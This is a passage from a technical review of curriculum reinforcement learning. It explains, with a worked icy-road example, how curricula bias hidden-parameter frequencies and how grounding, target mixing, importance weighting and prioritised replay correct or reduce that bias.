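Another approach is to begin with whatever levels are easiest to learn from and move gradually to P̄. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, present a method of this kind called CURROT. At each update it replaces the current training distribution P_old with the P that solves

minimise W₂(P, P̄)

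subject to V(π, θ) ≥ δ wherever P(θ) > 0, and W₂(P, P_old) ≤ d.

W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The first constraint allows only levels where the agent already earns at least δ, and the second limits how much the curriculum changes at once. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which δ falls over time.

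Earlier methods measured the distance to the target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which doesn't account for how similar two levels are. Klink and colleagues show that such a curriculum can go from easy levels to a mixture of easy and hard ones, without any levels of intermediate difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) presents a related method, GRADIENT, which divides the path into stages, the last of which is P̄.

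Once training reaches P̄, the learner is optimising the right objective, so this approach removes the bias in principle. But the learner must then train on P̄ long enough to undo what it learned earlier, which can be slow. Suppose the car drives fast with probability x = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is the weight that training adjusts. With ice at 2%, the expected return is 1.8 higher for driving fast than for driving slowly, and the slope of the expected return with respect to w is 1.8x(1 − x). At x = 0.5 the slope is 0.45. If an icy curriculum has pushed x down to 0.001, the slope is 0.0018, or 250 times smaller, because the car almost never drives fast and so rarely experiences the higher return.

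The performance constraint can also cause bias. Klink and colleagues give the policy the environment parameters as an input, so it can learn to slow down on ice and then meet the threshold there, which it can't do when the ice is hidden. Suppose that 10% of real roads are icy, the curriculum begins with dry roads, and the threshold δ is 5. The car learns to drive fast and would earn −100 on any icy road, so ice stays out of the curriculum until δ falls below −100. Until then, the car would earn −1 per trip on average on real roads, where driving slowly earns 6.

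CURROT can also get stuck for geometric reasons. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a maze in which the straight line to the target runs through a wall, and CURROT's training goals collect against that wall. The paper's method measures distance in a learned space where tasks with similar transitions and rewards lie close together, and its goals moved through the gap in the wall. In the grid mazes, the method also drew three quarters of its training tasks uniformly from the whole range. This uniform sampling keeps every kind of task in training but does not give hidden parameters their true frequencies.

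### Mixing in target tasks

A simpler method takes each task from the target with probability ε and from the curriculum otherwise. The training distribution is then

εP̄ + (1 − ε)P.

The mixture reduces the bias without removing it. If half of the curriculum's roads are icy and 2% of real ones are, the hidden ice has the following effect:

| Share of episodes from the target | Ice rate in training | Best speed in training |
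|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | Slow |
| 80% | 11.6% | Slow |
| 95% | 4.4% | Slow |
| 97% | 3.4% | Fast |

About 96.6% of episodes must come from the target before the learner makes the right choice, which leaves the curriculum almost nothing to do.

*Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the mixture to robots. Its method, GCL, first trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on a limited set of reference tasks from the target. The VAE is a neural network that compresses each task into a short code and can turn new codes into new tasks. A teacher network then proposes codes based on the previous task and the robot's reward on it. A second learner, the antagonist, attempts the same tasks as the robot. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the robot's, which is an estimate of regret. With probability ε, GCL uses a reference task instead of the teacher's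 proposal.

The test was BARN, a benchmark in which a wheeled robot must cross a cluttered space without a collision. BARN's map generator stood in for the real world, with 70% of the maps for training and the rest for testing. A follow-up, *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the alternation and adds a four-legged robot moving through confined spaces. GACL's navigation figures are identical to GCL's, so they do not count as a replication.

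| Training method | Navigation success | Four-legged robot's success |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Curriculum designed by hand | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| CLUTR, an earlier automatic curriculum | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| GCL/GACL without reference tasks | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Full GCL/GACL | 81.9% | 79.2% |

The papers' headline gains over CLUTR, 6.8% and 6.1%, are relative. In percentage points, they are 5.2 and 4.6. The navigation results are averages over three runs with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

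Removing the reference tasks eliminated the gain, even though the VAE had learned from those tasks and the teacher's proposals still passed through it. In navigation, the robot with no curriculum trained only on reference tasks, and it did no better. The curriculum and the reference tasks therefore helped only when combined. But neither paper varies a hidden parameter and checks which policy the robot comes to prefer, so the results support mixing as a way to keep training relevant, but its effect on bias is untested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ε stays fixed during training and that the VAE may need more target data than some applications have.

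### Keeping generated levels close to the target

*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) makes a weaker assumption than naive grounding does: designers rarely know P̄, but they may have some levels drawn from it. The experiments use 512 such levels from a grid world where the agent must find a goal but sees only the squares next to it. In these levels, moss tends to lie near the goal and lava far from it, so the best policy is to follow the moss. The simulator can also produce levels where the moss is unrelated to the goal's position or leads away from it. A curriculum with many of those levels changes the probability that the goal is near the moss, which is a bias in a hidden parameter.

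DRED, short for data-regularised environment design, works as follows.

1. A VAE learns from the original levels.
2. The method picks pairs of original levels, interpolates between their codes and decodes the results into new levels.
3. The agent tries each new level without training on it. The level enters the buffer if the agent solves it at least once and its value loss, the average gap between predicted and actual returns, exceeds that of the lowest-scoring generated level already there.
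4. Training samples from the buffer by value loss and by time since the last visit. At first it uses only the original levels, and the share of score-based sampling that can also select generated ones rises steadily over the run.

On 2,048 unseen target levels, DRED earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method, averaged over five runs. It solved twice as many levels as the next best method on 448 edge cases that almost never occur in the original sample, and three times as many on mazes nine times as large. PLR⊥ and the other curricula that generated levels without reference to the target did poorly even on the 512 original levels, so memorising the training set does not explain their failure.

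An ablation suggests that the sampling schedule accounts for part of the benefit. When Garcin and colleagues replaced the VAE with random edits to existing levels but kept the schedule, the method still beat everything except full DRED. When they also removed the schedule, the levels soon drifted from the target and performance fell.

DRED reduces bias but doesn't remove it, because the VAE only approximates P̄ and sampling by value loss then changes how often each level appears. In the fruit game, for example, two levels that differ only in which fruit is correct would usually have different value losses, and the one with the larger loss would appear more often.

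Garcin and colleagues measure the effect of the shift with the ShiftGap, which is the agent's average return under the training distribution minus its average return over the original levels, weighted equally. In Miner, a digging game from the Procgen benchmark, the ShiftGap closely matched how much worse prioritised sampling did than uniform sampling. But a policy can have a ShiftGap of zero and still be wrong. For example, a car that has learned from an icy curriculum to drive slowly everywhere earns 6 on every road, so its ShiftGap is zero, even though it could earn 1.8 more per trip with a better policy.

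### When the true distribution is an estimate

All these methods depend on P̄ or on samples from it. Jiang and colleagues think P̄ is often available, either from empirical data or because the designer specified it, as in a game of chance. Garcin and colleagues think it seldom is. Unless the designer sets the probabilities, someone has to estimate them from data, for example by counting how often roads are icy.

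Even a correct method can learn the wrong policy if P̄ is wrong. Suppose the designers assume that 2% of roads are icy, but the true rate is 5%. A perfectly grounded learner will drive fast, which earns 10 − 110 × 0.05 = 4.5 per trip on average, even though driving slowly would earn 6. Training won't reveal the mistake, because the simulator uses the same wrong rate.

How accurately a rate must be estimated depends on how far it is from the threshold where the best policy changes. On the ice road, the threshold is 3.6%, which is 1.6 percentage points above the assumed rate of 2%. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n independent roads is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 2%, that is 1.4 points for 100 roads and 0.44 points for 1,000. The following table shows how often a learner that treats the observed rate as the true rate would choose the wrong speed.

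| True ice rate | Wrong choice with 100 roads | Wrong choice with 1,000 roads |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 26% | About 2% |

These figures assume independent observations. A hundred roads surveyed in the same cold week share similar weather, so they provide much less information than a hundred surveyed across the year. The survey must also detect ice with something the car lacks, such as sensors in the road surface.

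Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating P̄ during training from whatever target samples become available. With few samples, the designer's prior can change which speed seems better. If 3 of 100 roads were icy, driving fast would be better at the raw rate of 3%. If the designer started by treating all ice rates as equally likely, the posterior mean would be 4/102, or 3.9%, and driving slowly would be better. The expected return on this road is linear in the ice rate, so the decision depends only on the posterior mean.

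When θ has many continuous dimensions, counting no longer works, and a common alternative is to estimate the density ratio P̄(θ)/P(θ) directly. One trains a classifier to distinguish deployment levels from curriculum levels, using equal numbers of each. If it assigns a level probability c of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). With 100 roads of each kind, of which 2 real ones and 50 training ones are icy, c for an icy road is 2/52 and the ratio is 0.04, the same as from counting. The classifier can generalise between similar levels, but it cannot make up for having only two icy roads in the real sample. It also needs the hidden parameters as inputs. If its only inputs are the car's observations, and these are the same with and without ice, it will estimate a ratio of 1 everywhere and correct nothing.

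A designer with no usable estimate of P̄ can instead minimise worst-case regret, which requires no frequencies. On the ice road, the equilibrium policy described earlier keeps expected regret below 3.9 whether or not there is ice, but it almost always drives slowly.

If the designers know a rough range for the ice rate, they can choose less cautiously. Suppose they are confident that it lies between 1% and 5%, and they compare each policy with the best one for the actual rate. Driving slowly falls short by at most 2.9 per trip (at a 1% ice rate), and driving fast falls short by at most 1.5 (at 5%). If the car must commit to one speed, driving fast now has the smaller worst-case shortfall.

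## Importance weighting of environment choices

Naive grounding keeps ice as rare in training as it is on real roads. Importance weighting allows any amount of extra ice in the curriculum and corrects for it by giving each icy episode less weight and each dry one more, so that the averages match those in deployment.

### The identity

Let f(θ) be any quantity measured on level θ, such as the return of an episode. If the curriculum gives positive probability to every level that can occur in deployment, then

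Σ P(θ) × [P̄(θ) / P(θ)] × f(θ) = Σ P̄(θ) f(θ)

because P(θ) cancels. The ratio w(θ) = P̄(θ)/P(θ) is the importance weight, and P, which supplies the levels, is the proposal distribution. Under P the weights always average 1.

On the ice road, with ice at 2% in deployment and 50% in training, an icy road has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and a dry one has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted value of driving fast is

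0.5 × 0.04 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1.96 × 10 = 7.8

which is its value in deployment. Without weights it was −45. Driving slowly still comes out at 6, so the learner now makes the right choice.

In policy-gradient training, the weight multiplies everything that an episode contributes to the gradient:

E over θ from P of [ w(θ) Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The value network needs the weights too. If it learned from the unweighted returns of a car that always drives fast, it would predict −45 at the start of every road. Subtracting a wrong V(s) does no harm on average, because it affects all actions equally. But the TD error also uses V(s′) to predict the rest of the episode, so an error in V(s′) biases the advantage.

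The identity assumes that the curriculum picks the level before the agent plays it. Prioritised replay, which picks stored transitions by the errors they produced, needs a separate analysis.

### How much noise the weights add

A weighted average is right in expectation, but it may take many episodes to get close. The table gives the variance of a single weighted return when the car drives fast.

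| Ice rate in training | Weight on ice | Weight on dry | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (true rate) | 1 | 1 | 237 |
| 17% | 0.12 | 1.18 | 78 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 1.96 | 139 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 9.8 | 904 |

A standard error of 0.6, a third of the gap between the two speeds, requires about 660 episodes at the true rate, 390 with 50% ice and 220 with 17% ice. Some over-sampling of ice makes the estimate more accurate, but 90% ice requires about 2,500 episodes.

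The best proposal samples each level in proportion to P̄(θ)|f(θ)|, the size of its contribution to the average. Ice contributes 0.02 × 100 = 2 and dry roads contribute 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so the best ice rate is 2/11.8, or about 17%. Every weighted return is then either 11.8 or −11.8. If all the returns had the same sign, the best proposal would remove the noise completely, but finding it would require already knowing the average. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the best proposal for estimating how often a system fails. It draws only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities, and its formula contains the unknown failure rate.

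A common summary of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

With many episodes, this is close to the number of episodes divided by the mean squared weight. With 50% ice, the mean squared weight is 0.02²/0.5 + 0.98²/0.5 = 1.92, so by this measure 100 weighted episodes are worth about 52 ordinary ones. But the variances in the table imply that they are worth about 170 ordinary ones (237/139 × 100) for estimating the value of driving fast.

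The two figures disagree because the effective sample size depends only on the weights and not on the quantity we are measuring. It is a reasonable guide when that quantity is unrelated to ice. It is too pessimistic when the over-sampled levels cause most of the variance, as they do here. It can also be too optimistic, as it is for driving slowly, which earns 6 on every road. One ordinary episode gives that value exactly, but with 50% ice the weighted return is either 0.24 or 11.76, which has a variance of 33.

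Subtracting a baseline before weighting removes much of this noise. If we subtract the correct value of 7.8 from each return, driving fast yields 0.04 × (−107.8) = −4.3 on ice and 1.96 × 2.2 = 4.3 on dry roads. The variance is then 19, whereas sampling from the true distribution gives 237 whatever constant we subtract. A learner that weights advantages gets more of this benefit the more accurate its value network is.

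### What is left of the curriculum

If the weights cover the whole of θ, the expected gradient is the same as under domain randomisation, and the curriculum affects only the noise in the gradient estimate. In the fruit game, for example, a curriculum might make one-room levels ten times as common in training as in deployment, but each would then count for a tenth as much.

A designer can keep more of the curriculum by weighting only the hidden part of the level. As before, let m be the part that the agent can see, such as the map, and h the hidden part. With the weight P̄(h | m)/P(h | m), a level's effective frequency is

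P(m, h) × P̄(h | m) / P(h | m) = P(m) P̄(h | m)

which is exactly the distribution that naive grounding samples from. The difference is that the car actually meets a lot of ice.

Each icy episode has a weight of 0.04, so the average push towards better skid recovery is no stronger than under the true distribution, although it is less noisy. The car therefore doesn't necessarily learn to handle skids 25 times faster. To learn faster, the algorithm has to take larger steps, which it can do for the parameters that matter only on ice if it scales each parameter's step separately.

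### One weight or a product of many

When the curriculum draws θ once, at the start of an episode, the probability of the episode is P(θ) times the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. These other factors are the same under the curriculum and the true distribution, so they cancel in the ratio. The importance weight is therefore P̄(θ)/P(θ), regardless of the episode's length.

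If the simulator instead draws something new at every step, such as a gust of wind, the episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps. When the draws are independent, the mean squared weight is also a product, and it grows exponentially with the number of steps. A single θ with many independent parts has the same problem. An example is a road with 50 tiles, each icy with a true probability of 2%, where the curriculum changes the rate for every tile.

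| Ice rate per tile in training | Mean squared weight, one tile | Mean squared weight, 50 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 31 |
| 50% | 1.92 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

With a 10% rate, a thousand episodes have an effective sample size of about 32. With a 50% rate, weighting is useless. A typical training road at this rate has 25 icy tiles and a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. About 36% of real roads have no ice, but the curriculum would produce an ice-free road only once in 10¹⁵ roads, with a weight of 4 × 10¹⁴. In any realistic training run, nearly all the weights would be close to zero, and so would every weighted average.

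Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, ran into this problem while testing an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. The car follows another for 100 time steps and has to brake when the one in front stops. At each step, the detector may fail to detect the car ahead. Ten thousand ordinary simulations produced no crash. They then set the chance of detection to 50% at every step, which made 77 of 100 simulations end in a crash, and weighted the results. The estimated crash probability was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With 1,000 simulations, the estimate rose to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

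They also trained a proposal that lowers the chance of detection only at distances where a miss is dangerous. It produced 52 crashes in 100 simulations and an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The true probability is unknown, and the estimate's standard error was almost as large as the estimate. But the flat proposal's estimates were about thirty orders of magnitude lower and still rising as the number of simulations grew. This is typical of heavy weights, because the estimate is far too low until one of the rare episodes with a huge weight turns up.

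The designer can avoid long products by letting the curriculum control fewer quantities. In the icy driving experiments of Jiang and colleagues, each track has an ice rate q with density 15(1 − q)¹⁴. If the curriculum chose only q, and the simulator placed ice at random at that rate, the weight would depend only on q. If the curriculum drew q uniformly between 0 and 1, no weight would exceed 15 and the mean squared weight would be 7.8, regardless of the number of tiles.

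### Adapting the rate of a rare event

Two older algorithms choose the proposal automatically. The earlier one comes from Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. At each state s, a rare event occurs with known probability ε(s), whatever the agent does. The simulator's operator can change this probability to ε̂(s) but has no other control over the dynamics, which may be unknown. The weight of a transition is

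ε(s)/ε̂(s) if the rare event happens, and (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)) if it doesn't.

The algorithm applies the weight to the target of the temporal-difference update:

Δ = w (r + γV(s′)) − V(s)

Since the weights average 1, weighting the whole TD error would give the same expected result as weighting only the target, but the variance can be very different. If V already equals 7.8 on the ice road and half the roads are icy, the variance is 139 when weighting the target and 19 when weighting the whole error.

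To choose ε̂, the algorithm keeps two running averages for each state. T estimates how much the rare event contributes to the state's value, and U estimates how much normal transitions contribute. After each transition, it sets

ε̂(s) = |T(s)| / (|T(s)| + |U(s)|)

and keeps the result between δ and 1 − δ, so that both kinds of transition always occur. For a car that drives fast on the ice road, T tends to −2 and U to 9.8, so ε̂ tends to 17%, the best rate in the earlier table. For a car that drives slowly, the same rule gives 2%. The best amount of ice to train on therefore depends on the current policy.

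Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with ten normal states and one rare state, which came up once in a thousand transitions and carried a huge reward. Their algorithm was more accurate over 70 runs than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though they gave the latter 2,300 times as many transitions. Their algorithm also did almost as well as an earlier method that needs complete knowledge of the transition probabilities.

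A larger test used a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link fails about once every 1,460 days and an outage is very expensive. The algorithm settled on simulating one failure per link every 54 days. Its estimates converged quickly, while the ordinary method's were noisy and needed much longer runs to reach the same value.

In both tests, the policy was fixed and the algorithm only estimated its value. In the network test, a simple hand-written rule decided when to add capacity. Frank and colleagues prove convergence when the value function is a table or a linear function of features. They also assume that normal and rare-event states are distinct, so the agent can tell when a rare event has happened, which makes the problem easier than driving on ice the agent can't see.

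### OFFER

Off-environment reinforcement learning (*OFFER*; Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the idea to learning a policy. The simulator's operator can control certain environment variables, such as wind or friction, through a proposal distribution with parameters ψ. OFFER makes two updates after each episode.

1. It updates the policy with the importance-weighted gradient ĝ = w Σₜ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ûₜ, where ûₜ estimates the advantage.
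2. It changes ψ to reduce the total variance of ĝ, summed over the policy's parameters.

The expected value of ĝ is the same for every proposal with full support, so reducing its variance amounts to reducing the average of ‖ĝ‖². The slope of that average with respect to ψ is

−E[ ‖ĝ‖² ∇ log f(episode) ]

where f is the probability of the episode under the proposal. Step 2 therefore makes an episode more likely if its weighted gradient was large. Nobody has to say in advance which events matter.

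The first update also divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the curvature for that parameter, which is an approximate form of Newton's method. Some parameters may matter only during rare events, where rewards can be a thousand times larger, so a single step size would not suit all of them. Scaling each parameter separately lets a learner benefit from extra practice on rare events despite their small importance weights.

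The main test was a version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, a rare event shifts the landscape and multiplies all penalties by 1,000. Ciosek and Whiteson compared OFFER with a policy-gradient method that sampled the rare event at its true rate, and averaged the results over 48 runs.

When the policy had separate features for normal and rare episodes, OFFER learned to show the rare event about 80% of the time. It learned more slowly than the baseline on normal episodes but did much better overall. The baseline improved on normal episodes but barely reduced the average penalty, because rare episodes dominated the total.

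In an "aliased" version, the policy used the same features in both kinds of episode, so it could not distinguish them. This version is the closest match to hidden ice. OFFER settled at a rare-event rate of about 90% and again did much better than the baseline. It even caught up with the baseline on normal episodes, because what the car learned in rare ones carried over. The 90% rate makes sense because, if both kinds of episode last equally long, rare events account for 10 parts in 10.99, or 91%, of the expected penalty.

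OFFER also performed best in a version with four environment variables, where the rare event required two of them to be triggered together. It learned high probabilities for both triggers, but its settings for the two less important variables, slipperiness and jitter, varied between runs. In another test, a simulated three-joint robot arm had to reach a target without hitting a wall that was usually far away but occasionally close. OFFER learned to avoid the wall, but the baseline failed to solve the task.

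These results are good evidence that weighting makes rare events learnable, but weaker evidence about bias. Ciosek and Whiteson did not train a policy on the altered event rates without weights, so we can't tell how much the bias would have changed the policy or how much of that change the weights corrected.

OFFER provably converges to a local optimum under nine assumptions. The proposal must give positive probability to every possible episode. The objective must be convex in a region around the optimum, and the parameters must stay in that region throughout training. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The remaining assumptions are a bounded third derivative, bounded moments for the gradient and the inverse curvature, positive curvature estimates, and a value estimate of a form compatible with the policy. Under these conditions, a poor proposal can slow convergence but not prevent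 it, although a mean squared weight of 10¹⁴ would make convergence too slow to be useful.

Both algorithms predate the large networks and level buffers of current curriculum methods, and they used small or linear models. Later work has much more flexible proposals. Innes and Ramamoorthy and Corso and colleagues both train neural networks to set the probabilities at each step according to the current state. Corso and colleagues also combine several proposals, because a system may fail in several different ways and one proposal may find only one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they give the best proposal for a random choice a as

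q*(a | s) = Q(s, a) π(a | s) / V(s)

where Q is the expected return after a, and π is the true probability of a. This is the same principle as the 2008 rule: sample each outcome in proportion to its contribution to the value. But both of these later methods estimate how often a finished system fails. They don't train a policy, so they leave open how well the new proposals would work on a policy that is still changing.

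### When the ratio is wrong or missing

Importance weighting cannot correct for conditions that the curriculum never includes, such as ice. In the earlier case where 10% of real roads are icy and all the training roads are dry, every dry road has a weight of 0.9. Driving fast then has an estimated value of 9 and driving slowly 5.4, so the learner still wrongly chooses to drive fast. Sampling a small fraction of levels from P̄ restores the missing support, although rare levels will then have large weights.

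Level buffers have a similar problem, because a level outside the buffer has probability zero until it enters. If θ includes continuous quantities such as friction, P̄ has a density over infinitely many levels, while the buffer puts all its probability on a few hundred points. The ratio P̄(θ)/P(θ) is then not a usable weight. Averaging over all the buffers that training might have produced would require a distribution that nobody can compute.

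A cruder correction is to weight the levels in the buffer so that each counts equally. In the earlier example of a buffer with replay probabilities of 73%, 12% and 15%, the weights would be 0.46, 2.8 and 2.2. This corrects for the uneven replay, but not for how levels were selected for the buffer. If a designer knows which hidden feature matters, it may be better to weight by group. For example, the icy levels in the buffer could share a total weight of 2% and the dry ones 98%. This makes the ice rate exactly right, but it doesn't correct any other hidden feature, and it assumes that the icy levels in the buffer resemble icy roads in general.

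Weights also become wrong if the curriculum changes and they are not updated. If the learner keeps using 0.04 and 1.96 after the ice rate in training has risen from 50% to 70%, the weighted data correspond to an ice rate of 4.5%. This is above the 3.6% threshold, so the learner starts driving slowly. The remedy is to store with each episode the probability that the curriculum gave its level when it was drawn, and to compute the weight from that probability. Each weighted episode then gives an unbiased estimate even if the curriculum has since changed. Ciosek and Whiteson's convergence proof uses the same fact to allow ψ to keep changing.

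### Reducing heavy weights

Several standard techniques limit the damage from very large weights, but most bring back some of the bias. The table shows their effects on the ice road when the curriculum uses 90% ice. The effective ice rate, which is the share of the total weight on icy roads, determines the learner's choice of speed.

| Method | Weight on ice | Weight on dry | Effective ice rate | Speed favoured | Variance, driving fast |
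|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 0.022 | 9.8 | 2% | Fast | 904 |
| Clipping at 5 | 0.022 | 5 | 3.8% | Slow | 245 |
| Flattening, exponent 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.1 | 30% | Slow | 192 |
| Half of episodes from P̄, with weights | 0.043 | 1.8 | 2% | Fast | 126 |

Clipping replaces any weight above a limit with the limit, so the levels that the curriculum under-samples most count for too little. In this example, a limit of 5 is low enough to reverse the learner's decision to drive fast, but a limit of 6 is not.

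Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. The effective distribution is then proportional to P̄(θ)^η P(θ)^(1−η), which gives the true distribution at η = 1 and the curriculum's at η = 0. More training data won't remove the bias from either clipping or flattening.

Self-normalising divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. The estimate of a quantity that never varies, such as the return from driving slowly, is then exact in every batch. The method is biased, and the bias can be severe in small batches, but it shrinks as the batch grows. With 90% ice and batches of 10 episodes, 35% of batches contain no dry road, and for these the estimate for driving fast is −100. The average estimate across all batches is about −29, while the true value is 7.8. With 100 episodes per batch, the average is 7.5.

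A defensive mixture draws a share α of the episodes from P̄ and the rest from the curriculum, and computes the weights for the mixture:

w(θ) = P̄(θ) / [αP̄(θ) + (1 − α)P(θ)]

No weight can exceed 1/α, and there is no bias. In the earlier half-and-half mixture, 26% of the training roads were icy. Weights of 0.077 for icy roads and 1.32 for dry roads would correct the learner's choice of speed. The variance would be 84, and the lowest possible is 78.

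Innes and Ramamoorthy note that using a defensive mixture at each state does not limit the product of the ratios. With α = 0.5 at every step, each ratio is at most 2, but the product can reach 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 steps. Choosing between P̄ and the curriculum once per episode instead keeps the total weight at or below 2. On the road with 50 tiles, though, the curriculum's episodes would still have weights near zero, so the learner would learn almost entirely from the half drawn from P̄.

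Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, treat the choice of weights as a trade-off between bias and variance. They found that, when data were limited, optimising the weights together with the model significantly improved the final layers of image and text classifiers compared with using standard weights.

### Weights in large neural networks

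The identity guarantees the right objective, but a large network may learn much the same function with or without importance weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with importance weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. These weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that the networks labelled as dogs. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on 82% of test images, slightly more than the 78% for networks that differed only in their random initialisation.

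This happens because a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy on one class to gain it on the other. Suppose the loss on an example is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin by which the network gets it right. Multiplying this loss by w is the same as reducing m by ln w. A weight of 256 reduces it by only 5.5, which becomes negligible as the margins keep growing during training.

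Penalising large network weights or using batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. Removing examples from one class also changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not change them back. A student project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), repeated the experiments on a small scale and reached the same general conclusion.

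*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows that if a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent tends to the boundary with the widest margin regardless of the weights, which affect only the speed. If it cannot, the weights help determine the final solution. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the finding that weights do not change the final solution to squared-error regression, very wide networks and weights that change during training. Regularisation helped only when it was strong enough to make the fit to the training data significantly worse.

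Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that importance weights lose their effect because of the loss function rather than the size of the network. The weights continue to matter if the loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. They prove this for linear classifiers, and in their neural network tests such a loss raised accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the usual choice. In their theory, cubing the ordinary importance weights gave the best results, so even a successful fix may not use the weights in the identity.

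Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps for the rare ones. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70. In their simplified model, training with and without weights ends at the same solution, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

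How far this applies to curricula depends on whether the network can fit every outcome. On the ice road it can't, because the same grey tarmac is followed by a return of −100 on some trips and 10 on others. The best weighted prediction for that input is 7.8 however large the network is, so the weights still affect what it learns. This matches the case where Xu and colleagues found that the weights help to determine the solution.

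A finite buffer could change that. If a network replays the same 500 tracks many times, it may learn to recognise each one by its shape and memorise where the ice is. It could then fit all the training outcomes, so the weights would stop mattering, and what it memorised would not help on a new track. Byrd and Lipton saw something similar when they mislabelled 5% of the training images. The network still fitted all the labels, and the weights still had little effect. Their experiments, like the others here, used supervised learning, so the risk to a reinforcement learner is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

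### A recent use of flattened weights

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses importance weights to correct a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model learns from answers by an early version of a language model. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like those examples, and the predicted rewards become less accurate. Ackermann et al. retrained the reward model on the same answers, weighting each pair by its probability under the current language model divided by its probability under the early version.

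An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so the raw weights can be enormous. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 10¹⁰⁰ into 1.26. They also used a mixture of 90% old distribution and 10% new in the denominator. This adds bias because all the data still came from the old distribution, whereas a defensive mixture avoids that bias by also drawing the data from the mixture.

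On a summarisation task with a small language model, the method raised the share of summaries that a separate, stronger reward model scored above reference summaries from 62.9% with standard PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. But the method also changes a penalty that keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself. In single-run comparisons, the share was 59.6% with standard PPO, 67.5% with only the penalty changed, and 71.7% with the full method. Most of the gain in these runs therefore came from the penalty, and one run per method is too few to say how much the weights added. The method beat standard PPO with exponents between 0.001 and 0.03, with no clear trend. Exponents this small make the weights nearly equal, so they can have made only a small part of the full correction.

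## Weighting experience that was selected by its outcome

A curriculum selects a road before the car drives on it. Some learning algorithms also select which drives to train on once the results are known. If they select more of the surprising or successful drives, they train on too many lucky or unlucky ones, even when every road came from the true distribution.

### Prioritised experience replay

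Many agents store their past transitions in a buffer and train on each of them several times. The simplest method samples the buffer uniformly, which wastes updates when most transitions are routine. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a task with n steps, where one wrong action ends the episode and the only reward comes after the last step. Random actions succeed once in 2ⁿ attempts, so transitions from failed attempts vastly outnumber the useful ones.

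Their method gives transition i the priority

pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

where δᵢ is the TD error from the last time the agent trained on it, and ε is a small constant that keeps the priority above zero. The probability of drawing the transition is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

and the algorithm multiplies its error by the weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N P(i)))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. (These are not the α and β of earlier sections.) Setting α = 0 gives uniform replay, and α = 1 makes the probability proportional to the priority. With β = 1, the weight is a full importance weight, and the average update is the same as under uniform replay. With β = 0, there is no correction.

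Schaul and colleagues start with a partial correction and raise β steadily until it reaches 1 at the end of training. They argue that a small bias matters little early on, when the policy and value estimates are changing anyway. They used α = 0.6 and a starting β of 0.4. On 57 Atari games, the method raised a strong baseline's median score from 111% to 128%, where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, and made it learn about twice as fast.

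### A gamble that looks better than it is

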